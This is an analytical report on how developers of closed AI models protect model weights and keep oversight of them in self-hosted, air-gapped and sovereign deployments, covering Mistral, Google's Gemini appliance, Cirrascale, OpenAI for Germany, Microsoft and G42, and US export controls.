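Mistral's limits on use are much looser for self-hosting customers than for those on its own platform. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) bans content related to weapons development and "military and warfare", among other things, but it exempts products on the infrastructure of customers and partners. The exemption was still in place in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments*. Self-hosting customers must still obey the law, and Mistral's audio products remain subject to the policy wherever they run. Partner customers may also switch off Mistral's filters on the model's answers, but are then solely responsible for its output.

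European law restores some of Mistral's oversight. The EU's AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers who use such a model to help Mistral implement safety measures, to give it reasonable information about risks and to report serious incidents within 48 hours. Mistral may also withdraw the model if it reasonably decides that the risk has become unacceptable. Mistral has since revised the document, but its March supplement for self-hosting customers still incorporates its terms on AI law. Mistral would need the customer's cooperation both to receive the reports and to withdraw the model.

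As with Cohere, the custody terms do little to protect a model that is already public. For example, anyone can download Mistral's recent flagship, which is 267 gigabytes, from Mistral AI's *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*.

### The French armed forces

AMIAD, the AI agency of the French armed forces ministry, signed a first memorandum with Mistral in March 2025, the Ministère des Armées announced at the time. A framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025, which the ministry made public on 8 January 2026. The agreement runs for three years, according to Army Recognition. Its value is undisclosed, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*, which cites the French magazine L'Usine Nouvelle.

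The agreement gives all the armed forces and the ministry's other departments access to Mistral's models, software and services. It also covers public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Mistral plans to fine-tune models on defence data, which would make the resulting weights sensitive for the ministry as well as valuable to Mistral.

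Mistral said it would deploy the models on "France's own infrastructure", with full control over data and technology, but gave no further detail about where they would run. The ministry's communiqué promised "sovereign" command of the tools, according to Clubic's *Le Français Mistral AI signe un accord majeur et historique* (2026). Neither phrase identifies a data centre or network, or indicates whether the machines handle classified information.

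It is also unclear who administers those machines. AMIAD manages the agreement, but its staff may not hold the administrator passwords. The closest precedent is GenIAl, the ministry's internal AI platform. It runs on the infrastructure of DIRISI, the forces' joint network directorate, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026). If Mistral's closed models run in the same way, military administrators could presumably copy the weights. But GenIAl uses openly published models, and neither Mistral nor the ministry has said whether it will also run Mistral's closed ones. Because the agreement includes services, Mistral's own engineers may also work on the ministry's systems.

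The known uses range from office work to operations. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint research on robotics, automation and embedded systems (AI built into equipment). Thierry's *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (2026) reports that the partnership covers drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a military robot unit. If the robots carry any closed weights, an enemy could obtain them by capturing a robot.

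The military ban in Mistral's usage policy would not prevent this work, since it doesn't apply to models on the ministry's infrastructure. The private agreement may contain its own limits. The safety duties that Mistral derives from the AI Act may not apply to the ministry either, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Nobody has published the agreement's custody terms. Mistral's standard contract would let an auditor into the customer's premises and computer systems once a year, but a defence ministry would probably insist on auditors with security clearances or refuse the visit. Mistral could still put a distinct watermark in the ministry's copy without access to the network it runs on.

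## Google: Gemini on customer premises, protected by hardware

Google tries to prevent its models from leaking, whereas Mistral's watermark can help to identify a customer after a leak. Google licenses its closed Gemini models on machines in the customer's building. These machines are designed to run the model without ever letting the customer read the weights. The product is part of Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud for buildings that Google doesn't own.

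### The connected and air-gapped forms

In April 2025, Google announced its plan to offer Gemini on customer premises (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). SC Media reported that in late August Google released an air-gapped version and a preview of a connected one. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) give 3 September as the start of the connected version's public preview.

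In the connected form, the customer buys the machine and Google runs the software on it. The customer must order a particular Dell server with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specify every part, including the rack rails. The machine weighs 113 kilograms and can draw 11 kilowatts. Once it is in place, a Google technician visits to install the software. The only model Google Cloud lists for this machine is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models.

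The air-gapped form takes more work to deploy than the connected form. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google surveys the site and designs the system, and a hardware company then ships complete racks to the customer. The system needs no link to Google. One difference between the two forms, according to Sambi (2026) in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, is that Google supplies the machines for the air-gapped form, while the connected form runs on the customer's own.

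Sambi also announced a preview of newer Flash models for connected customers, on NVIDIA's more recent Blackwell GPUs. Dell describes a configuration with Gemini Flash 3 models and NVIDIA B300 chips.

The named early adopters include three Singaporean public bodies: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), which works on national security; GovTech, the government technology agency; and HTX, which develops technology for the police and other home affairs services. SC Media also lists the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and a firm called Liquid C2. In a post by Google, CSIT's deputy chief executive said that CSIT had helped Google plan the air-gapped product and test its deployment, and that it looked forward to building AI agents for national security missions with Gemini. None of these bodies has given details of its contract for the model.

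In the United States, Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services that DISA has provisionally authorised at Impact Level 6, which covers data up to Secret. Shirodkar said in 2025 that the air-gapped product was also authorised for Top Secret work. Google separately has an agreement to put its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

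### How the weights stay locked

Google has published only part of the design. Google Cloud says that confidential virtual machines and remote attestation protect the weights "in use". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that confidential computing covers both the CPUs and the GPUs. But Google's public description of the connected form doesn't cover how Google encrypts the stored weights, what releases the decryption key or whether the GPUs must also pass attestation. Google's design is probably similar to the standard one for a sealed model, which fills these gaps as follows.

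The developer encrypts the weights file and keeps the key on its own server. The customer can then store or copy the encrypted file but cannot run the model without the key.

When the customer's machine starts, it records the software it loads, a process called measured boot. Before each program runs, the machine computes a hash of it, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the program, and stores the hash where later software can't rewrite it. Any alteration will show up in the record, though measured boot doesn't necessarily stop the altered software from running.

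The model runs inside a confidential virtual machine, which Google's certified server protects with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). According to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*, TDX isolates the virtual machine from the rest of the server, encrypts its memory and lets it produce signed evidence about itself.

The virtual machine now requests the key from the developer's server, which sends back a random number. The processor puts that number, the recorded hashes and a public key that the virtual machine has just created into a statement, and signs it with a secret built into the chip. In a full design, each GPU signs a similar statement about its own firmware and settings, because the GPUs hold the weights while the model is running and a well-sealed processor could otherwise pass the weights to an exposed GPU.

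The developer's server checks that genuine chips produced the signatures, that the hashes match software the developer has approved, and that the random number is the one it just sent. If all three checks pass, the server encrypts the weight key with the virtual machine's public key, so only that virtual machine can decrypt it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and sends them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.

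When the machine loses power, its memory loses its contents, including the decrypted weights and the key. An encrypted copy of the weights may remain on a drive, but the machine has to pass the checks again before it can use the copy.

### One key request accepted and another refused

Suppose a tax office installs such a machine. (The office and values are invented, and real hashes and random numbers are much longer.) On Monday the machine starts with the developer's software, whose hash is 4C1E. The developer's server sends the random number 731, and the processor signs a statement containing both values. The server finds 4C1E on its approved list, the key arrives, and the office has a working model a few minutes later.

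That night an administrator adds a small program to copy the decrypted weights to a portable drive, and restarts the machine. The hash is now B907. The server sends a new random number, 268, and receives a signed statement containing B907 and 268. Since B907 isn't on the approved list, the server doesn't release the key.

The administrator could resend Monday morning's statement, but it contains 731 and the server will accept only 268. Changing the number would invalidate the statement's signature. The administrator is left with an encrypted file, and the tax office can't use the model until somebody restores the original software.

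Google's connected form repeats its check for as long as the model runs. It requires a constant internet connection that carries a "heartbeat" between the machine and Google. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down and the customer loses Gemini until the heartbeat resumes.

The heartbeat also gives Google a practical way to withdraw a model, which Cohere seems to lack. Google could presumably stop accepting the machine's reports, and the model would shut down within about half an hour. Google presents the heartbeat as a security check and has not said it would use it to enforce a contract. A customer planning for a dispute with Google, or for a war, would still have to assume that Google could use it to shut the model down.

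Connected customers also depend on Google in a smaller way. In the preview, programs get access to the model with credentials whose keys expire after 14 days, so the customer has to keep generating new ones. Google lists this as a known problem, which suggests it isn't a deliberate control.

### Keys, updates and expiry without a connection

An air-gapped machine can't get a key from a Google server. For ordinary software, Google describes a process in which someone downloads the file on a machine with internet access, carries it across on a portable drive and compares a checksum, a number computed from the file, to confirm that it hasn't changed on the way. Google has not publicly explained how the key for Gemini reaches the machine, or whether the weights travel by the same route.

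Google could put a key server inside the customer's building. The air-gapped product already includes a key management service and hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices for storing keys), though these may be there only for the customer's own keys. A local server could check the processor's statement as a remote one would, using Intel and NVIDIA certificates loaded beforehand. But if a chip maker later withdrew its trust from a compromised chip, the local server would have no record of this until someone carried in an updated list.

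A technician could instead load the key once, during installation, so that the machine can recover it only while running the approved software. The customer could then restart the model after a power cut without help. With either method, Google loses the ability to refuse a later request, which is its main means of control in the connected form.

As with Cohere's models, an air-gapped customer could ignore new versions, including ones that fix a security flaw in the sealed software.

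Google has not described an expiry date for air-gapped copies of Gemini. A sealed machine could enforce one better than Cohere's containers can, because an administrator who removed the check from the software would change its hash and lose the key. The clock would again be the weak point, because an air-gapped machine can't get the time from Google's servers the way connected machines do.

### Cirrascale's appliance

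On 22 April 2026 Cirrascale, a San Diego company that rents out AI computing, said it would offer Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud in "both connected and fully air-gapped environments". VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) has the most detailed account, from an interview with Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers. Gemini runs on a Google-certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. The server can be in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's building, and either Cirrascale or the customer owns it.

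A preview opened immediately, and VentureBeat reported that general availability would follow in June or July. In June, Google's release notes for the connected version still listed only the September 2025 preview. Neither company appears to have confirmed since then that the product has left preview.

Cirrascale's offering is a version of Google Distributed Cloud, and Google had already let connected customers buy and own the server in 2025. Driggers stressed that the model runs "completely outside of Google", and VentureBeat contrasted this with Google's own Distributed Cloud, which overstates the difference. The new claim is that a server Google doesn't own can run Gemini with no connection.

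That claim is hard to fit into Google's public descriptions. The certified Dell server with eight GPUs matches the connected form, which shuts down after half an hour offline. The air-gapped form can stay offline, but Sambi wrote on the day of Cirrascale's announcement that this form runs on hardware supplied by Google. However, *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026), a post on Cirrascale's site under a Google Public Sector byline, repeats that customers can run the model fully air-gapped. Google's contract for the air-gapped product also allows customer-owned systems if Google approves them in writing. The most likely explanation is that Cirrascale sells a variant that Google permits but has not publicly documented.

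Driggers also called the model "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing. The model Google documents for the connected server is Gemini 2.5 Flash in a version labelled "128k", presumably the number of tokens it can handle at once. Shirodkar had advertised that Gemini could analyse a million tokens. Sambi's announcement, made on the same day as Cirrascale's, offered connected customers only Flash models, while Google's air-gapped form includes the more capable Pro line. A customer would need to ask Cirrascale which model it was getting.

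According to Driggers, the weights exist only in memory: "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." But Google's certified server has six drives, totaling about 92 terabytes, for data belonging to the virtual machines that run Gemini. Its eight GPUs have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the drives could hold an encrypted copy of any model that fits in the GPUs' memory. Driggers may mean that only the unencrypted copy disappears. If he means that the machine stores no copy at all, the customer would have to load the model again after every power cut. Downloading a terabyte takes more than two hours at one gigabit per second, the minimum speed Google requires for the connected form. A customer with no connection would have to wait for a delivery.

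Driggers offered two ways to install new versions. The appliance can connect briefly to Google over a private line, or Cirrascale can wipe it, take it away and deliver a replacement. The swap would suit an air-gapped customer and return the old copy of the model to the vendor, which solves part of the deletion problem in Cohere's licence. But a classified site may refuse to let a used server leave the building. Even Google's standard parts list includes a Dell service plan under which customers keep failed drives. The plan protects the customer's data, but any encrypted weights on a failed drive would also stay with the customer.

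Driggers also said that the appliance shuts down and records a marker when it detects tampering, and must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Google's public description of the connected version includes the shutdown after a failed attestation but not the marker. It isn't clear which kinds of tampering the appliance can detect.

### What Google can see

Attestation lets Google check which software is running on which chips, including any content filter that is part of the approved software. SiliconANGLE reported that the product includes tools for detecting harmful content. Google hasn't said whether these tools are inside the sealed part or are settings the customer can turn off.

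The hashes don't show what the model is used for, so Google can't tell from them whether it is summarising tax forms or drafting a spy's messages to deceive an official. The processor's statement also doesn't show where the machine is, although in the connected form Google could get some idea from the machine's internet address.

In the connected form, Google also receives much other information. Logging is always on, and Google Cloud lists dozens of measurements that the machine exports to Google Cloud's monitoring service, including the number of successful requests, the number of distinct users and the volume of text going in and out. Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* explains that customers set up models through their Google Cloud accounts, so Google can also tell when they do this.

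| | Connected | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the software running | Continuous reports to Google | No live reports |
| Amount of use | Requests, users and tokens, exported to Google's monitoring service | Calculated on site and not visible in Google's console |
| Condition of the machine | GPU load, memory use, temperature, power and errors | Stays on site unless the customer passes it on |
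| Prompts and answers | Google says the customer's data stays on site, but the machine contacts a "recitation check" service | No route out |

These counts can reveal an odd pattern, such as one user sending requests all night, but not its purpose. The count of distinct users may understate how many people use the model. In the preview, customers have to get access through service accounts, which are identities for programs, so a thousand employees using one internal chatbot might appear as a single user. The measurements go to the customer's own account on Google's cloud, and Google hasn't said whether its staff check them for signs of misuse.

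The customer's firewall must let the machine contact a Google service that checks for "recitation", Google's term for an answer that repeats existing text too closely. Some information derived from the model's answers may therefore leave the premises. Google doesn't specify what the machine sends, which could be a passage of text or just a set of hashes. Google Cloud also tells connected customers that they can keep all of their data on their premises, so a cautious customer would want to know how the recitation check is consistent with that claim.

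The customer can't easily check this for itself, because the sealed software is closed to the customer too. Google Cloud says that customers in its public cloud who don't want to rely on Google's word can have an Intel service check the attestation instead. For the connected form, Google describes doing the check itself using Intel's certificates, and mentions no independent verifier acting for the customer.

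Google sees almost nothing while the model runs behind an air gap. Billing takes place on site, and the figures don't appear in Google's console, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. Sambi describes a tool that can log every request, but the customer would hold the records. A vendor that charges a flat price needs to know even less, because it doesn't have to count tokens. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises a single licence fee per server, and Cirrascale offers flat, per-user and per-token pricing.

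### What the customer promises

Google relies on hardware for much of the protection that Cohere and Mistral seek through their contracts, so its published terms are ordinary. The June 2024 version of Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* allowed the customer to make "a reasonable number of copies" of the software for backup. The customer could not otherwise reproduce the software beyond what it needed for permitted use, or distribute it to third parties. It also had to follow any restrictions in Google's documentation and give Google a sufficiently detailed written report on its use of the software.

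Backup copies do little harm without the key if the weights are encrypted, though a right to make them would be alarming if the customer held readable weights. The written report has the same weakness as Cohere's, which it resembles, because it comes from the party whose conduct is in question. Google has since replaced the 2024 terms. The current terms extend the Google Cloud software licence to equipment that the customer owns or operates only if Google has approved the system in writing beforehand, which gives Google a chance to assess a host before any weights arrive.

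Google's general terms for US government customers, which are not specific to Distributed Cloud, require the customer to make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised use and to tell Google promptly if it learns of any. The customer may not copy or reverse engineer the services. If these terms apply to its purchase, an agency that found an employee trying to open the sealed machine would probably have to report the attempt to Google.

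Google's public installation requirements for the connected form cover floor space, power, cooling and network cables in detail but don't mention guards, cameras or a locked room. Google may deal with these in private contracts, and a government data centre will usually have them anyway, but the omission matters because physical access is the main weakness of this kind of hardware protection.

### Physical access to the processors

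In autumn 2025 several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat confidential computing. One team, led from KU Leuven in Belgium, used about $50 of equipment against machines with an older type of memory. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used less than $1,000 of equipment against machines with current DDR5 memory, including ones protected by Intel's TDX. Google's certified server uses both DDR5 and TDX. The researchers didn't attack Google's product, and Google may have added defences it doesn't describe.

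TEE.fail describes an attack that can read secrets from protected memory and, in some cases, obtain the keys a processor uses to sign its attestation statements. The theft of a signing key is more serious for a developer, because someone who has one can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. TEE.fail shows that this could also undermine the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs. In the tax office example, the administrator could run the altered software and send a validly signed statement that it was the approved version. The developer's server would then release the key and log a normal request.

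Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, an exclusion that Thiergart and colleagues had also noted. The exclusion is reasonable in a large cloud data centre, where the cloud company guards the building and the customers whose data needs protection never touch the machines. In Google's arrangement, the weights must be protected from the customer, who owns the building.

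How much this matters depends on who the thief is. The administrator in the Cohere example needed only an ordinary portable drive. To steal the model from Google's machine, the same person would need specialist skills, unusual equipment and enough time alone with an expensive server that colleagues expect to be running. The equipment's low cost doesn't include the researchers' expertise. Google's hardware protection would very probably have stopped someone like the employee who leaked miqu, which makes it substantially better than a promise of confidentiality.

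This protection offers much less against a host organisation that itself wants the weights. A state agency could assign a team to the problem, buy a second server to practise on and work for months without anyone asking what it was doing. The heartbeat might not reveal the attack, because a machine with stolen signing keys can keep sending convincing reports. Air-gapped deployments have no heartbeat, and they are where Google offers its more capable Pro models.

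Google can choose its hosts, and many of them have little reason to steal the model. A US defence agency that already has a licence would gain little from the theft, and a bank would risk its business. Putting the appliance in Cirrascale's data centre would also keep it away from the customer's staff, although Google would then have to trust Cirrascale. The risk is greater when the host is a foreign government or a company that such a government can pressure. Driggers told VentureBeat that he hoped to supply private Gemini to smaller countries that require data to stay within their borders and have no Google cloud region.

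## Germany and the United Arab Emirates: two forms of sovereign deployment

A government that uses a foreign AI model may worry that the vendor or the vendor's home government will read its data or cut off the service. A sovereign deployment is meant to reduce that risk through local control. Germany and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) both want to use American closed models this way. The German plan depends on a domestic operator, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. In the UAE, Microsoft and the US government attached security conditions to the technology.

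### OpenAI for Germany

In September 2025, OpenAI, SAP and Microsoft announced "OpenAI for Germany", a service for employees of German governments and public administration. SAP (2025) planned to launch it in 2026. The service would use Delos Cloud, SAP's subsidiary for public-sector customers. In OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Microsoft Azure "the platform for Delos Cloud".

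It is unclear whether the service has launched. Delos was still taking on partners in June 2026, when the consulting firm Sopra Steria agreed to help public bodies move to the Delos cloud, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud* (2026). This is weak evidence of a launch, because public bodies can move to that cloud without using an OpenAI model.

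It is also unclear who will own and administer the servers that run the models, or whether those servers will store the weights. If a ministry employee asks the model to summarise a confidential file, Delos could compute the summary in its own data centre, using a copy of the weights held there. Or it could run only the chat application and forward the file to an OpenAI model on servers that Microsoft operates. Nadella's promise of the "highest standards of sovereignty" fits the first design better, but doesn't rule out the second.

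If Delos forwards requests, Microsoft's machines process the ministry's file, and OpenAI and Microsoft keep custody of the weights. If Delos runs the model itself, OpenAI may see only what Delos chooses to report. Delos' administrators can then probably copy the weights, unless OpenAI has sealed them with something like the attestation in Google's appliance.

Even under the first design, Delos would depend on Microsoft for software and updates. Delos could inspect each update before installing it, which would make it harder for Microsoft to add a backdoor, but fully checking that much code is probably impractical. Delos could also refuse updates, but its cloud would then have known security flaws.

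### German security approvals

SAP's German security authorisation covers a different cloud. In June 2026, SAP (2026) announced that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had authorised SAP Cloud Infrastructure to process information marked "VS-NfD", the lowest of Germany's four classification levels. SAP developed this platform itself from open-source technology. The authorisation applies to SAP's data centres around Walldorf and St. Leon-Rot, where only security-cleared staff operate the systems. SAP describes the authorisation as a step towards full BSI approval.

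SAP lists Delos Cloud as a separate product, so this authorisation doesn't extend to OpenAI for Germany. It is unclear whether Delos has its own authorisation. If it does, that authorisation would mainly concern the government's information rather than OpenAI's weights, as an American Impact Level does.

The German government is also paying for an alternative, a federal AI cloud. Its digital ministry awarded contracts worth almost €250 million in May 2026, according to Dr. Web's *KI-Cloud für den Staat* (2026). T-Systems and SAP received 70 per cent of the work, and a group that includes Schwarz Digits received the rest. The ministry requires open standards and open-source components, and plans to move its existing AI platform, KIPITZ, to the new cloud. If an American supplier withdrew a model, agencies could still run their applications there, though they might have to use a weaker model.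 Dr. Web points out that SAP's own software is proprietary and hard to leave, so agencies can become dependent on a German supplier too.

### The Microsoft and G42 assurances

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, in April 2024. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Microsoft (2024) said that a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" supported the deal. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drafted it in consultation with both governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions*.

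Microsoft said in November 2025 that the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer screening. The text is apparently not public, so details of the more specific duties come from press reports and from documents G42 showed to visitors.

US export licences added a second set of conditions. In September 2024, the Commerce Department licensed AI chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. The licence denied access to the Chinese government, people physically in China and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). It also prohibited training models there for people from Country Group D:5, a US list of countries under arms embargoes.

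*The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, has the fullest account of G42's controls. It was written by four American researchers who visited the country in late 2024. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation but had no say over the text. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* adds some detail about the buildings.

| Subject | Reported duty or control | Basis |
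|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Locked-down sites, physically separate computing equipment and only Western hardware | Semafor's reporting on G42 |
| Staff | Personnel security rules, and no access for employees of Chinese organisations | G42 documents seen by CSIS; the 2024 chip licence |
| Customer screening | Identity checks, with particular attention to customers who train frontier models | G42 documents seen by CSIS |
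| Audit | Inspections, retained records and notice to the Commerce Department of any non-compliance; tests by Pentagon contractors | Licence requirements listed by G42; an earlier Semafor report that CSIS cites |
| Onward transfer and use | Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or militaries; no use for surveillance | Press reports that CSIS cites |

These duties are much more specific than anything public about Delos, but their strength is hard to judge. The researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft and found its security consistent with normal commercial practice. They could not fully verify G42's claims and doubted that commercial controls would stop a state.

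G42 said it had voluntarily adopted over 100 controls from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST. FedRAMP High, the baseline that RAND includes among its requirements for resisting leading state hacking groups, draws about 400 controls from the same catalogue. G42's count may leave out controls that other rules already required, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that "over 100" is less demanding than it sounds.

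G42's closeness to the state weakens customer screening in the UAE. In March 2025 the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, for a sovereign cloud to run government services. Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, attended the signing as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. A screening team at G42 would therefore have to be ready to refuse a customer whose senior officials include the company's chairman.

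The ban on surveillance also depends on someone reporting a breach. CSIS cites a Wired investigation into hacking and mass surveillance by the Emirati government and the company DarkMatter, much of which G42 reportedly absorbed later. Microsoft could sue G42 or withhold services if it discovered a breach, but it would be accusing a company in which it owns shares. Before the rules changed in July 2026, the US government had less of a conflict of interest and could threaten to refuse the next chip licence.

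The US government was also working to see more of what happens at G42's sites. After a meeting in March 2026, the State Department praised G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment" that was already operating, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", a military term for a display that several parties share. This could become a strong verification right if it gave American officials live information about customers and workloads, but the public summary doesn't specify what they would see.

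### Are frontier weights in the UAE?

Some closed weights are almost certainly in the UAE. Microsoft has said it uses its GPUs there to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. A GPU has to load a model's weights to compute its answers, so copies must at least have been in the memory of those machines. Microsoft hasn't specified which models these are or whether local drives store them permanently.

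Licences from the Biden administration let Microsoft accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 NVIDIA A100 chips in the UAE, and licences from September 2025 let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

Microsoft operates this equipment, so G42 doesn't necessarily have administrator access to the weights. But the G42 group is Microsoft's landlord, since Khazna develops the buildings. As of 2021, G42 owned 60 per cent of Khazna and the state-owned telecoms company e& owned the rest. CSIS notes that e& has a separate agreement with the Chinese company Huawei that covers energy-efficient networks and extends to data centres. It isn't known whether this agreement affects any building Microsoft uses.

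In a Reuters interview carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), Smith acknowledged the problem of hosting weights abroad. He said nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was using them and that a solution was at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area for the chips and weights with restricted entry. The separate computing equipment Semafor described resembles this idea, but its report doesn't establish that Microsoft built the vault for its own models.

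G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank. It is the first phase of a campus planned to reach five gigawatts. In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country and that the first 200 megawatts would be online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said the 200 megawatts were still expected in 2026, but that it was unclear how far the work had progressed. No public source confirms that OpenAI's weights are at the site, though they will probably arrive once it starts serving OpenAI's customers.

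Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video. By September the UAE was redesigning the larger campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, according to a Reuters report cited by The National. Dispersal makes it less likely that one missile will stop the whole service, but if each site needs its own copy of the weights, thieves will have more places to steal them from.

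### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which added model weights to the Commerce Department's list of controlled exports. The rule, which lasted a few months, covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations unless the developer had published their weights.

That is a large training run. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would need about 145 days to reach the threshold. The rule measured only the computing used for training, so it could miss a capable model trained very efficiently.

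The rule required a licence to send covered weights to most places, but exempted companies from the United States and close allies if they met security conditions for storing the weights. Data centres that wanted standing approval to receive AI chips also had to accept conditions on cybersecurity, physical security, staff and reporting.

This system would have given American cloud companies an advantage. CSIS explains that a company such as Microsoft could qualify to build data centres around the world under a single authorisation, while an Emirati company would need a country-specific one and face tighter limits on chips. The rule thus favoured arrangements where the host country supplied the building and an American company kept the machines.

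The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying. It said the rule "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The withdrawal included the entry for model weights, so no developer ever had to meet the storage conditions.

### What governs transfers now

Without that entry, sending a closed model to a German data centre ordinarily probably requires no specific US licence. Older restrictions on military uses and particular customers still apply. The Commerce Department can also tell a company by letter that it now needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic on 12 June 2026.

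That letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, transferring them within a foreign country or releasing them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. By the end of June, the government had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

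The letter rests on uncertain law. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that a foreigner who sends a prompt and receives an answer never gets the model's technology, because the weights stay on the provider's servers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument. But the essay accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. The US government would therefore have a better case for controlling a copy on a foreign host's servers than ordinary online access. If a host chooses local weights for greater independence, US export law may apply to it most clearly under that arrangement.

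The US government has relied mainly on chip controls for the UAE, and it loosened them in July 2026. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies. It still requires a licence for advanced AI chips unless every recipient is an Emirati government agency or an approved company. The approved companies include certain American AI firms and their subsidiaries, and two firms based in the UAE.

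The two Emirati firms have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies. If they miss the deadline, they have to apply to keep their approval. G42 is presumably one of them, since Emirati officials have reportedly promised that it will become a US company with mostly American owners. This change might give G42, the UAE's national AI champion, easier access to chips.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the rule gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. This is about right for chips if G42 is on the approved list, although some uses and customers still require a licence. The Commerce Department had used licences to limit Chinese access and impose other security conditions, and an approved company no longer needs those licences. The article also argues that Washington will have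 less visibility into how weights are protected in the Gulf, and it found no new Emirati security commitments in return.

The agreement between Microsoft and G42 is a separate contract, so the July rule doesn't cancel it. The older licence conditions may still apply to chips that Microsoft imported under them, although this is unclear. New chips can be imported without such conditions, so the protection of any model weights on them will depend more on agreements between the companies.

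### The dispute over foreign access and shut-off

Host states have good reason to fear foreign access to their data. US authorities can use the CLOUD Act to compel an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Moving a server to Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi doesn't prevent this if Microsoft can still read what is on it. UAE law also requires some records to stay in the country. This generally includes the health data held by M42, a G42 healthcare company that has collected about 700,000 DNA samples.

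G42 representatives told CSIS that a foreign government could obtain data from the Core42 and Azure system but couldn't read it because it is encrypted. This can work if the Emirati customer holds the keys and Microsoft can't use them. But a model has to work on decrypted text, so the claim also depends on confidential computing. A German operator could use the same method to protect ministries' files.

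As with Google's appliance, the developer then can't easily discover misuse, such as a security agency using a model to track dissidents. This matters more in the UAE than in Germany, given the reports about DarkMatter and because German courts, journalists and parliament have more power to expose abuse. A developer has to rely more on the host country's institutions as the technical protection gets stronger.

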